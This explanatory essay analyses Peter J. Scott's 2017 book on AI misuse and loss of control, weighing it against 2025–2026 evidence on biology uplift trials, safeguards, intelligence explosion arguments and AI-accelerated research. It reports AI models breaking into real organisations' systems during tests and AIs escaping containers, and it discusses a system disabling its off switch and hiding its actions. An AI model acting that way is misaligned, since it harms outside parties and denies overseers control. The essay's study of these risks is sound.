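# Peter J. Scott's "Crisis of Control" (2017): two dangers from advanced technology and the hope beyond them

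## The book, its author and its central claim

*Crisis of Control: How Artificial SuperIntelligences May Destroy or Save the Human Race* (2017) is a popular book by Peter J. Scott, a computer specialist and coach based in British Columbia. Scott argues that fast technical progress creates two dangers at once: people may use powerful tools to kill on a huge scale, and they may lose control of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. If humanity gets past both, he thinks the same technology could bring a far better life than anyone has now, but failure could end the human race. Nitrosyncretic Press, a very small American publisher, published the 258-page paperback in February 2017, and an audiobook read by Scott followed in 2018.

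The publisher's description names "twin threats stemming from exponential advances in technology", which are easy access to weapons of mass destruction for terrorists and AI that could take over infrastructure. Scott put the two possible outcomes most starkly in *Can We Control Our Intelligent Machines?*, an interview that VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, published in August 2017. There he spoke of a "new utopia" on one side and the "destruction of the human race" on the other. Step by step, the argument runs:

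1. Technology, AI included, is improving exponentially, and nobody is likely to stop it.
2. This progress gives small groups and even single people the means of mass killing (misuse).
3. The same progress will lead to superintelligent AI, which people may be unable to direct, correct or stop (loss of control).
4. Either misuse or loss of control could destroy the human race.
5. People can still avert both, if they act early and grow in ethics as well as in technical skill.
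6. If people avert both, the technology will bring a new utopia.

Conclusion: humanity is heading for destruction or utopia, and what people do now decides which.

The twin threats and the hope of a way through them come from the publisher's description. The claim that nobody will stop AI, the call for ethical growth and the word "utopia" come from interviews Scott gave later in 2017. His SpeakerHub profile has a milder conclusion, that technology will leave people "greatly helped or gravely harmed", depending on how they act now.

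Misuse and loss of control share a cause, but each could happen without the other. A terrorist with a home-made pathogen doesn't need superintelligence, so premise 2 could hold even if AI research stalled. The publisher's description attributes the weapons danger to technology in general, but six months later Scott told VOA that the danger came from AI, which might let someone make a killer virus in a garage. The wider version seems closer to the book. One anonymous listener praised Scott's audiobook for covering how easily humanity can already kill itself without AI.

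Scott's premises also allow a middle course, in which a virus kills millions or an AI failure wrecks a power grid, and the world then recovers to a life that is neither ruined nor utopian. To conclude that there are only two extremes to choose between, he must also assume that technology this powerful leaves no stable middle ground. He came near this assumption when he told VOA that "the further we get, the more volatility there is", because the effects of technology keep getting larger. That is a reason to expect more extreme outcomes, but a much weaker reason to think that ordinary ones will disappear.

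### Terms

For lay audiences, Scott defines AI as software that does something a person can do but cannot write down the steps for; his usual example is recognising a face. He gave this definition on the late-night American radio show Coast to Coast AM, in *Challenges of AI / Consciousness After Death* (2021), and again in 2022 on the podcast Conversations on Applied AI, where he conceded that it covers only part of the field. In conventional software a programmer writes each rule, whereas a face recogniser adjusts itself on many examples until its answers are right. The people who trained it cannot fully explain how it reaches those answers, which is one reason to worry about control.

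Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work a person can. The AI of 2017 was narrow. For example, a program that beat the world's best players at a board game could do nothing else. Scott sets the bar for AGI rather low, saying on Conversations on Applied AI that an AI as bright as a five-year-old would be enough "because we know how to teach a five year old". Superintelligence is well beyond AGI, and whether it would take days or decades to get from one to the other is among the most disputed questions in the field.

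An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. A virus that killed several million people would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not meet this definition, so examples of mass death are not enough to support premise 4.

Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct match what people intend or value. Intentions and values can differ, since an AI may follow an instruction to the letter and produce a result that nobody wanted. Scott sometimes uses the word more loosely. On Coast to Coast AM he spoke of aligning the *development* of AI with human values, so that companies and governments would put better education and cures for disease first. That concerns the priorities of the people in charge, and a society could get those right and still build a machine it could not control. The vocabulary was still in use in 2025, when *Will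 Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* listed superintelligence, AGI, alignment, exponential growth and existential risk among its keywords.

Scott told Coast to Coast AM in 2021 that the total size of all AI models was doubling every three months. This is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Four doublings a year would make the total 16 times as large after one year, 256 times after two and about a million times after five. Conventional computing power, which doubles every two years or so, grows less than sixfold in five years. With AI models doubling every three months, half of the final total is added in the last three months, which helps to explain why Scott compares AI with global warming. He thinks that by the time the effects are obvious, it will be too late to prevent them. However, his figure measures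 size, and a model twice as large is not twice as able. The total also can't keep doubling every three months for long, because computers and electricity cost money.

### Peter J. Scott

According to his publisher, Scott earned a master's degree in computer science at Cambridge, then worked for over thirty years as an employee and contractor for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the Californian centre that builds and flies robotic spacecraft. He began in the navigation section, which steers spacecraft to targets a billion miles away, and later moved to computing infrastructure and security. However, the host of Conversations on Applied AI says he spent sixteen years at JPL, and the podcast AI and the Future of Work says he left NASA altogether. Scott explained on Conversations on Applied AI that he had continued to work for JPL as a remote contractor, which probably accounts for the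 shorter figure. Simon Fraser University's *Peter Scott* also describes him as a JPL contractor.

Scott's background is in keeping large computer systems running, not in AI research, and his fears reflect that. In World Religion News' *Exclusive Interview with Peter Scott* (2017), he warned that a mere bug in an AI "could cause our demise" long before any machine became conscious, and that the security of the world's networks was far from good enough.

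Alongside this work Scott trained as a coach. He holds a certification from the International Coaching Federation and others in neuro-linguistic programming, a set of techniques from the 1970s for changing how people think and communicate. Psychologists have found little good evidence for these techniques. He has described coaching as a reaction to "being a computer programmer all day", but he later came to see computing and coaching as parts of one problem. On Conversations on Applied AI, he compared them to the two worlds of C. P. Snow, the British novelist and scientist who complained in 1959 that scientists and literary intellectuals no longer understood each other. Scott argues that technologists are building something whose human consequences they are poorly equipped to judge, while the people who study character and motivation do not follow the technology.

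He has a more specific reason for wanting to join the two. Programmers, he told World Religion News, create software "in their own image, after a fashion", and their bugs in particular hint at values such as integrity. He expects AI to reflect its makers' morals in the same way, so that better people would make safer machines. Premise 5 depends heavily on this idea, which is an observation from his working life and not the result of a study. It is also the main difference between Scott and writers who treat AI safety as an engineering problem.

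Scott took up the subject after he became a father. "When I had children, I realized the peril their future was in," he said on The Quiet Warrior Show (2020), adding that he already had the communication skills to make a difference. He described himself to World Religion News as "just a father trying to protect his little girls".

In June 2020 Scott started a podcast, Artificial Intelligence and You, promising listeners guests ranging "from neuroscientists to science fiction authors". It had reached its 281st episode by November 2025. His second book, also called *Artificial Intelligence and You*, came out in 2022. Its publicity is calmer and includes a complaint about sensationalism over AI. It lists bias, privacy and lost jobs before coexistence with superintelligent machines, which comes last.

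### The debate from 2014 to 2017

Scott drew directly on *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom observes that humans dominate other animals because of a few distinctive abilities of the human brain. If machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, they might gain power in much the same way, possibly beyond human control. He argues largely through thought experiments, and the interviewer in *Letter from Utopia* admired the book's "meticulous, cosmos-encompassing" examples. Scott told World Religion News that Bostrom had outlined several ways in which an AI "trying to do exactly what we told it could wipe us out", and that he began spreading his own message when he realised how likely those scenarios were. Thought experiments can show that such scenarios are possible, but Scott gave no estimate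 to support his own claim that they are likely.

Famous people had taken up Bostrom's theme by then. A month after Scott's book appeared, Shermer (2017) collected the best-known warnings in a magazine column, *Apocalypse A.I*. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and Bill Gates said he was concerned. None of the three was an AI researcher, so their warnings are better evidence of how far the idea had spread than of whether it was right.

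James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* had covered similar ground for general readers a few years before Scott's book. In Coast to Coast AM's *Artificial Intelligence Special* (2016), Barrat complained that many AI experts dismissed the dangers. He described the technology as "capable of great good or great harm", which is close to Scott's pairing of destruction and utopia. Many people rejected Barrat's forecast that AI could surpass human intelligence within about a decade, but WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026) said his predictions now "feel increasingly plausible". Scott's additions were to treat terrorism alongside runaway AI and to look for much of the remedy in psychology and ethics.

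In July 2017, a few months after *Crisis of Control* appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, publicly called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible, and Elon Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. World Religion News asked Scott who had the better case. He answered, "In the short term, Zuckerberg is right; in the long term, Musk is right," and said the line between short and long term "could be as small as twenty years".

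His reason was that software would soon begin to improve its own ability to learn. One day, he said, this would produce an AI with the intelligence of a frog. Within a week it would match a high-school student, a day later it would pass Stephen Hawking, and within a month it would be beyond human conception. That timetable requires an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each gain brings the next one sooner. Steady doubling would not produce it. Scott offered no evidence for the week, the day or the month. Premise 1 can therefore be true, with AI improving at a steady exponential rate for decades, even if the sudden leap he described never happens.

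He was more careful about dates. He told VOA that machines might learn to program and maintain themselves in 10 years or in 50, and in 2022 he was still describing AGI as "an unknown distance off". He also warned World Religion News that the next couple of years would not prove either side right, which meant his long-term claim could not be tested early. He expected AI to drop out of the headlines for a while once the hype wore off, as it had in earlier "AI winters", when disappointment reduced interest in the field. The lull never came. Five years later, he said on Conversations on Applied AI that he still half expected one, even though everyone he had asked told him no.

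### Kind of book and reception

*Crisis of Control* is a popular warning, not a technical study. The publisher promised "clear, provocative, and sometimes humorous language" for readers with the courage to face unpleasant facts. Scott discussed the book with general audiences, including listeners of a small-business radio programme. In The Small Business Advocate's *Why is now the time to worry about artificial intelligence?* (2017), he discussed why people needed the warning then, rather than ten years earlier or later. He had also addressed this question in an earlier interview with World Religion News, saying that thinking machines had seemed perhaps five hundred years away twenty years before, but recent progress had brought them much closer.

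The book came from a small publisher, Nitrosyncretic Press. Mark Olson, reviewing an earlier title from the press in *Robert A. Heinlein*, called the firm a "micro-press" that its owner, James Gifford, had evidently set up to publish his own guide to the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. Gifford and Scott knew each other through their shared enthusiasm for Heinlein. The Heinlein Society's *Kansas City 2007* lists both men on the steering committee of the Heinlein centenary convention.

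Hardly any named critic seems to have reviewed *Crisis of Control*, so the serious objections to its argument come from people writing about the same claims elsewhere. Anonymous reviewers on Audible mostly liked the audiobook, praising its clarity and jokes. One advised buying it soon because "the shelf-life will be quite short" for books of this sort.

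## The first danger: people misusing powerful technology

Scott's first danger is that technology will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of terrorists and even average people. In his interview with VOA, he gave the example of someone in a garage who "could create a killer virus that could wipe out millions of people".

Terrorists want to kill but mostly lack the means. Almost all ordinary people lack the will too, so giving them the means is dangerous only because there are so many of them that a few will want to kill. Scott's claim therefore depends on three premises: the means of mass killing are getting cheaper and easier to use, at least a few people want to use them, and defences are not improving as fast.

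### Why the number of people matters

The risk of disaster depends heavily on how many people have access to a technology, as a simple calculation (not Scott's) illustrates. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of trying to cause a disaster with it and succeeding. If N people have access, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^N. This is about 10% for a million people and 63% for ten million. For a hundred million, a disaster is almost certain, even though each person's chance of causing one stays the same. The risk also accumulates over time. If a million people have access for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is again about 63%.

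The 1 in 10 million figure is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 1 in 10 billion, ten million people would cause a disaster about once in a thousand years. The calculation also assumes that people act independently, that each is equally likely to cause a disaster, and that this likelihood stays the same as access spreads. But the first people to master a dangerous technique are usually trained scientists with careers to lose. Those who come later may include more people who wish to do harm, but they will probably be less skilled. Police and vaccines also make an attempt less likely to succeed.

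### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, is the best-known philosophical version of this line of thought. It uses an example very close to Scott's garage, in which do-it-yourself biology tools might one day let anybody with basic training kill millions. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. In one thought experiment, he imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make at home.

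Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop people from planning crimes in secret, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He calls those few the "apocalyptic residual".

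Bostrom is more cautious than Scott in that he doesn't claim the urn contains a black ball, but his remedy is far more coercive. He concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance, whereas Scott puts much of his hope in healing the human heart. Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would be enough, and the calculation above helps show why. If half of the would-be killers had a change of heart, the yearly risk would fall from about 10% to 5% with a million people, and from 63% to 39% with ten million. With a hundred million, it would still be above 99%.

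Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written about AI and quantum computing, raises a similar concern without the urn metaphor. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) asks whether science is "democratizing Armageddon" by giving individuals and small groups ever more power for good and ill. Nielsen's concern is that someone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a set of simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says nobody knows of such a recipe today, but he thinks people will probably find one and that superintelligent AI would speed up its discovery. Whether a discovery is ruinous also depends on what else exists at the time, so the order in which people invent things matters. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another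 that is already immune.

The economist Robin Hanson was not persuaded. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that people often warn that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs or hacking, but that he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. This is a fair complaint against Scott, who says the danger is growing but gave VOA no figures. It has less force against Nielsen, because a recipe for ruin could arrive as a single discovery that past data would not predict, just as statistics on bomb damage up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima.

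### Obstacles in the garage

A reader commenting on Scott's interview doubted that AI could enable an average person to make biological weapons. The reader wrote that such a person would need to understand what the AI was saying and have access to working equipment and biological material.

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much these obstacles used to matter. *Vital Foresight*, by the futurist David Wood, says the cult recruited so many graduates of top universities that people called it "the religion for the elite". The cult acquired explosives, chemical weapons, a Russian military helicopter and samples of anthrax. In 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. They had hoped to kill far more, but their biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

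Aum is good evidence that some people want mass death, and that in the 1990s money and educated members were not enough to bring it about. The cult had bought equipment and samples, so much of what it lacked was probably know-how, which AI might supply. Nielsen thinks developing weapons capable of mass death is probably already far easier than it was in Aum's time.

### Trials of AI help

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a tool improves a person's ability to do something. The best way to measure it is to give AI to some people and not to others. An early attempt, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had only about ten volunteers, too few to support firm conclusions.

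In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The AI models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology.

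Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. But AI users got further through most of the steps, and 69% of them learned to grow cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

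This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the other hand, the participants had an easier task than someone working in a garage, because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials. That removed two of the VOA reader's three obstacles, and 94% of the participants still failed.

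In a later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) put part of the blame on the AI. They went through the participants' chats and notebooks for one of the hardest tasks. The original analysis had credited 56 AI users with choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main difficulty. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had tried an approach that could have worked. Many of the rest had gone wrong at a planning step done entirely on a computer, where the models often gave bad advice. Among the 29, the success rate was 41%, though they may have been the more able participants. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

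When the whole task is on a computer, AI already makes a large difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17%, an increase of between three- and fourfold. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. More worryingly, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

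Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar gain in planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute's later results were more mixed. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete one kind of genetic design from start to finish.

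How much of this reaches the real world depends on what skills an attacker needs. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic laboratory technique in weeks. Expert judgement, such as diagnosing a failed experiment when no manual covers the problem, takes years, but they think the simplest route to a weapon doesn't require it. The 2025 trial only partly supports them. Over half of the internet group learned to grow cells, but hardly anyone in either group finished the whole sequence.

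If expert judgement turns out to be necessary, AI can't yet reliably supply it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41% of the marking criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided.

Even a large uplift in laboratory skill would not raise the danger by as much, because an attacker must also want to kill, and must avoid detection and spread the disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters estimated a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold uplift.

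### Safeguards and defences

Some AI companies now treat the danger as real. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 could significantly increase what a malicious user can do, including by giving them abilities they could not find elsewhere. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic also regards several of its models as able to help people with only basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. That comes close to Scott's garage scenario. However, this judgement comes from the company's own assessments, and nobody has shown an amateur completing a weapon with AI help.

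It also concerns known weapons, whereas Scott's phrase "create a killer virus" could mean inventing a new one, which is harder. Researchers have used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria, but eukaryote (2026) argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that even these owed so much to a virus in the training data that they hardly count as new.

Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check what users ask and what the model produces. When a classifier detects risky biology, it sends the request to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this arrangement when Fable 5 came out in June. At first the classifiers blocked almost all biology, including harmless questions about health. In August Anthropic narrowed them, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%, but they still diverted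 work in virology and toxicology. This made the model unsuitable for much professional research, so the company is developing separate access for vetted scientists.

Such filters do not stop everyone. In the computer-based trial, which used 2025 models, Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of AI users showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that safeguards were improving but that every system it tested was still vulnerable, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. One company's filters also do not apply to its rivals' models. Some developers let anyone download their models, and users can then remove the safeguards.

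Trained scientists may need closer watching than amateurs. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for research that could have supported weapons work. Anthropic blocked them, though no law required it to. Trained scientists are far fewer than the average people in Scott's example, but they can recognise bad advice and already know how to work in a laboratory. Gounder also points to gaps in the screening of DNA orders, which is meant to keep dangerous genetic material from the wrong customers. Better screening would strengthen the last of the VOA reader's obstacles, however good AI became at giving instructions.

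AI is also helping the defence. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) reports that a vaccine designed with AI at the University of Cambridge passed an early trial in healthy volunteers. It appeared safe and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses, and the team hopes to use the same method against flu and Ebola. A vaccine that works on a whole family of viruses could be ready before an attack, whereas one for a single virus usually can't be made until that virus appears. But an early trial doesn't show that a vaccine prevents disease, and even an effective vaccine protects only the people who receive it.

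## The second danger: losing control of AI

The publisher's description of Scott's book gives the second danger as "artificial intelligences that could take over our infrastructure". Six months later, Scott described it differently to VOA, warning that someone might cause a disaster "accidentally or deliberately" through the networks that connect the world's infrastructure. He called this a crisis of control, meaning "whether we can control what we create". But a saboteur who succeeds in using AI to black out a country has not lost control of anything, so his attack belongs with the garage virus under Scott's first danger.

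### Who chose the harm?

Loss of control differs from misuse because nobody chooses the harm. It also differs from an accident. People can still put an accident right once they notice it, but after losing control they can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

The saboteur's blackout is misuse, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes something closer to an accident. In four security tests, the company's Claude models broke into the computer systems of real outside organisations. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the open internet. Nobody wanted the break-ins, and Anthropic could still stop the models and notify the victims.

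The standard example of losing control of AI is Bostrom's thought experiment, which Shermer retells. People build an AI to make paperclips, and when it runs out of raw material, it uses whatever atoms are within reach, including those in human bodies. Its makers didn't intend any deaths, but they can't stop it. An accident could also lead to loss of control. The software bug that Scott feared "could cause our demise" would do so only if nobody managed to switch the software off in time.

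The two dangers need different remedies. Restricting access to powerful AI reduces misuse because fewer people can use it to do harm. It does much less to prevent loss of control, since a company that keeps its best model to itself still runs it on its own computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophe from misaligned models as less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. The report also has separate threat models for misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, as the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains.

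Solving the control problem would not prevent misuse. An AI that did exactly what its user intended would be more dangerous in a terrorist's hands than one that was harder to control. Some measures help with both problems. Guarding a model's files keeps criminals from stealing them and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Monitoring can catch an attack in progress, whether by a user or by the model itself.

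### Machines that learn to program

Scott's account of how people could lose control of AI starts with office work. According to the publicity for a radio interview with him, an AI may well be able to learn any job that consists of turning one kind of information into another. Programming is such a job, because a programmer turns a description of what software should do into code. Scott told VOA that programming and maintaining the machines themselves was also "a knowledge-transfer function". When machines learn to do it, he said, they will "transform the world in an instant", because they will do it so much faster than people.

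AI is software, so an AI that can program can work on its own successor. In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

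Bostrom turned this into a rough formula, which Brundage (2015) describes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, or dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is effort ("optimization power") and R is difficulty ("recalcitrance"). At first people supply the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the AI supplies most of it, so O rises with I.

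Suppose O is proportional to I. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, each doubling takes less time than the last, which is what Scott's leap from a frog to Stephen Hawking in just over a week would require. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate. Scott's claim of "in an instant" therefore depends on an assumption about difficulty that he did not defend.

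Brundage collected several doubts about an intelligence explosion. Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology improve faster. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, suspected that AI research might hit a wall of complexity, which could also explain why whales, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control. Brundage thought Bostrom had shown that an explosion was worth studying but had hardly settled whether one would happen.

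### Why a capable machine might have unwanted aims

A machine that programmed very quickly and always did what people meant would be a great benefit, so speed alone is no reason to expect trouble. Bostrom expects trouble because of two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent as intelligent as Einstein could have counting blades of grass as its only goal, so people can't rely on a machine to become good as it becomes more intelligent.

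According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals require many of the same intermediate steps. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes smarter and acquires resources. The paperclip machine would resist being switched off simply because it couldn't make paperclips while off.

A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous. Brundage compares it to a genie that does what people asked for rather than what they wish they had asked for. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI told to keep humans "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

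The likelihood of such a machine depends on how people build it. Bostrom was writing before today's language models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing and then from people's ratings of their answers. Nobody gives them a single goal to maximise. They may absorb human values this way, or they may learn only to give answers that people rate highly.

### Shermer's objections

Michael Shermer, an American science writer known for debunking, was unconvinced by all this. In his March 2017 column, he first argues that an AI apocalypse would require a long chain of events. He quotes the robotics professor Alan Winfield, who listed the steps that must all occur: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand fully how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts consuming resources, and people fail to pull the plug.

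A forecast that depends on many steps can easily fail, but the strength of this objection depends on how likely each step is. If each of five steps has a 50% chance, the chance of disaster is about 3%, but at 90% each it is about 59%. One of Shermer's readers replied that the first two steps were the same, since it would be hard to keep a human-level AI from learning how it worked. Winfield's second step may not be needed, because human researchers improve AI without fully understanding it. The same reader added that even an improbable disaster of this size would justify spending some money on prevention.

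Shermer also argued that AI was developing slowly enough for people to build in checks. He quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether humans wouldn't notice a machine getting out of hand and turn it off. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was already working on an off switch, the "big red button". Two readers objected that a clever enough system might disable the button, and one of them added that it might hide what it was doing, both of which are examples of instrumental convergence. Noticing has turned out to be harder than Schmidt supposed, even without a superintelligence. Anthropic did not find one of the four break-ins it reported until August 2026, although it had happened in January. To check for others, the company had to scan roughly 481 million transcripts.

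Shermer's remaining objections concern psychology. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that stories of AI takeover project the mind of an ambitious alpha male onto machines, which might just as well solve problems without any wish to dominate. The writer Michael Chorost argued that an AI that wanted anything would live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from us. Pinker's point is a good answer to films about vengeful robots, but the paperclip machine needs only a goal, not a wish to dominate, and a chess program pursues checkmate without emotion. Punishment works only while people still have the power to impose it. One reader told Shermer that he had avoided Bostrom's argument, and the reader was right.

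Shermer's last argument was that predictions of apocalypse have a "zero percent historical success rate". The rate could hardly be anything else, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. The many failures are still a good reason to distrust prophets who name a date.

### Scott's changing dates

Scott mostly avoided naming a date. He told VOA in 2017 that machines might learn to program in 10 years or in 50. By 2022 he gave no range of his own. He called AGI "an unknown distance off" in Grammens's *What AI Means for Your Life, Your Work, and Your World*, a Conversations on Applied AI interview, and recalled a remark by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that it could take five years or 500.

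His one clue to when AGI might arrive was that, after eight years and billions of dollars, cars that could drive themselves anywhere looked "further away than ever". If they needed general intelligence, he reasoned, AGI was probably more than five years off. For the same reason, he half expected an AI winter. He stressed that AI was still fragile. A program could master a video game and then have to start its training again because someone had moved the paddle by a few pixels. He thought the end of that fragility would be the first sign of a road to AGI.

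In 2026 Scott was treating loss of control as a current problem. The notes for his podcast, AI and You (2026), describe an August episode about existential risk and recent cases in which AIs had "escaped their containers", which he called a "slow-motion train wreck". In September he devoted two episodes to Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and author of the paper *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They discussed what control is, how to detect its loss as it happens, and why putting a human in the loop can fail. In 2017 Scott had left open what control is and had not distinguished between accident, sabotage and runaway machines.

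In 2017, Scott forecast that machines would learn to program in 10 or 50 years. The 10-year figure now looks much more accurate than the 50-year one, but he doesn't deserve much credit for that, because such a wide range would have fit almost any outcome. He also made a bolder prediction, that the world would change in an instant once machines could program. Machines have now learned a great deal of programming, and no such instant change has followed.

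### Evidence from 2026

If AI is starting to improve AI, the effect should show up first inside the companies that build it. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks looking for this effect at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

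The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the details could help other developers go faster.

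A doubling may sound modest beside Scott's frog. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies something much larger. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

- Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
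- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods goes up with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of two to three, which is roughly four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelvefold.

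She writes that if the acceleration reinforces itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her figures can also support the sceptics, because a tenfold increase in labour that only doubles the rate of progress suggests that Bostrom's R is large and rising. A single doubling of speed makes the exponential curve steeper, but an explosion would require the pace to keep increasing. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

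This is good evidence for premise 1, that AI is improving exponentially, and for the claim in premise 3 that progress leads to superintelligence. It is little evidence about whether people could control the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

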